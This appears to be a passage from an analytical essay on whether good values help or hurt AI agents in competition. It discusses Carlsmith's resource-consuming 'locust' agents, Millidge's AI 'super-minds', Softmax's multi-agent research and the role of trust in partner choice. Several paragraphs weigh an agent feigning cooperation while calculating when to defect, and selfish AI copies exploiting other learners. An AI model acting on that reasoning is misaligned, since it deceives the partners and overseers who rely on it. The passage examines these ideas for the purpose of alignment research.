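Carlsmith mostly discusses the advantages that less scrupulous agents have over good ones. A good agent may refuse to lie or steal, avoid effective strategies that cause suffering, spend resources protecting vulnerable people, or take time to reflect while a careless rival moves ahead. The rival that worries Carlsmith most is a "locust", an agent that values growth and the consumption of resources for their own sake. It might burn a galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner, which even an agent that wanted paperclips would consider a waste.

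Carlsmith distinguishes this problem from an arms race. In an arms race, both sides would prefer to spend less on weapons, so they have a reason to make a deal. A locust has no such reason, because it enjoys what everyone else regards as waste. Similarly, two selfish learners stuck in mutual defection might learn to cooperate, unlike a partner that defects whatever the other does.

Carlsmith concludes that the strategy-stealing assumption may well be false in important ways, and that the best futures probably require some limits on competition. But he concedes that choosing the rival from every possible set of values is a little unfair, and that real competition may never produce a locust. Good values could also have an advantage over some others. He is not certain that goals and intelligence are separable, though anyone who denies that they are needs a workable alternative.

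An audience member suggested that markets reward goodness, since companies compete to give people what they want. Carlsmith replied that markets respond to those who can pay. The payoff example has the same limitation, because the stronger agent has a selfish reason to treat its partner well only while the partner has something to offer or can resist.

### Collective ability, trust and the cost of pretending

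Defenders of the argument can reply that an agent's capability depends on the agents around it. Most human achievements depend on many people working together, so an agent that others will work with may accomplish far more than a cleverer one that works alone. Millidge argues that the difficulty of coordination limits the size of empires, since a ruler's generals and tax collectors may serve themselves. AI systems that could share thoughts directly might coordinate well enough to form much larger "super-minds". To attract members, a super-mind would need values that they could accept, so it probably wouldn't pursue only a narrow goal such as making paperclips.

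*Scaling alignment*, from Softmax, the company founded by Emmett Shear, describes a research program based on a similar idea. Softmax runs multi-agent reinforcement learning simulations to study "organic alignment", in which each agent learns its role in a group from the others. In *Softmax, Emmett Shear's new AI startup*, Shear argues that once agents share the right goals, getting smarter helps them stay aligned. The post's author asked whether this would hold only if attackers didn't have too great an advantage over defenders. According to Core Memory's *Emmett Shear Is Back With Softmax*, the agents are small networks in miniature game worlds, with at most millions of parameters.

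The experiments support the claim that groups can achieve more if their members care about each other's rewards. There is less evidence that teamwork makes a group more capable in general. When Zarov and colleagues trained copies of a language model to work as an organization, most of the organization's advantage over a single copy came from using more computation.

Collective ability also doesn't have to benefit anyone outside the group. A commenter on Millidge's talk objected that machines might develop trust and affection for each other without including humans. An AI system may not even need outside partners to form a group. Millidge notes that it could send a copy of itself where a human ruler would have to send a general. A selfish agent with reliable copies would have many of the benefits of teamwork without caring about anyone else. The learning rule DUOS, for instance, cooperated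 with copies of itself and exploited ordinary learners.

Another reply is that people and other agents will give more access to an agent they trust. Bostrom accepts part of this, noting that an agent may miss out on good deals if potential partners doubt that it will keep its word. It might therefore make keeping its commitments a final goal and let others verify that it has this goal.

Experiments on partner choice support the claim that cooperative agents can attract more partners, but they don't consistently show that those agents end up with higher payoffs. The generous bots that Jiang and colleagues studied eventually became more popular than human candidates, but not by enough to make up for what they gave away. None of these experiments rewarded trusted agents with better tools or more training, so the claim that being trusted makes an agent more capable still rests on argument.

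Pretending to be cooperative has disadvantages too. In Millidge's view, moral rules such as "do not steal" are partly shortcuts that save agents from calculating whether each theft would benefit them. In the payoff example, suppose one round in every 100 offers a safe chance to take all 12 points. The extra 6 points average only 0.06 per round, so if looking for these chances uses up more than that, the agent does worse than one that always shares. If a mistake drives away a partner with 50 rounds left to play, and the agent makes 2 points per round alone instead of 6, it loses 200 points.

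For agents with limited foresight, this may be an advantage of sincere cooperation, but none of the experiments penalized agents for the effort of deciding when to defect. The advantage should also shrink as agents get better at this decision. Millidge accepts that sufficiently intelligent agents might not need moral rules and could instead keep working out the best time to defect, even if it were never best to do so.

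Sincerity would have a more lasting advantage if agents could inspect each other's goals. Millidge thinks AI systems might do this by reading each other's code and internal states, which would make deception very difficult. A selfish agent would then have to change its goals to win its partners' trust, as Bostrom describes. The agents in the partner-choice experiments could see only each other's past actions, so these experiments don't test how much an agent would gain from goals that others could check.
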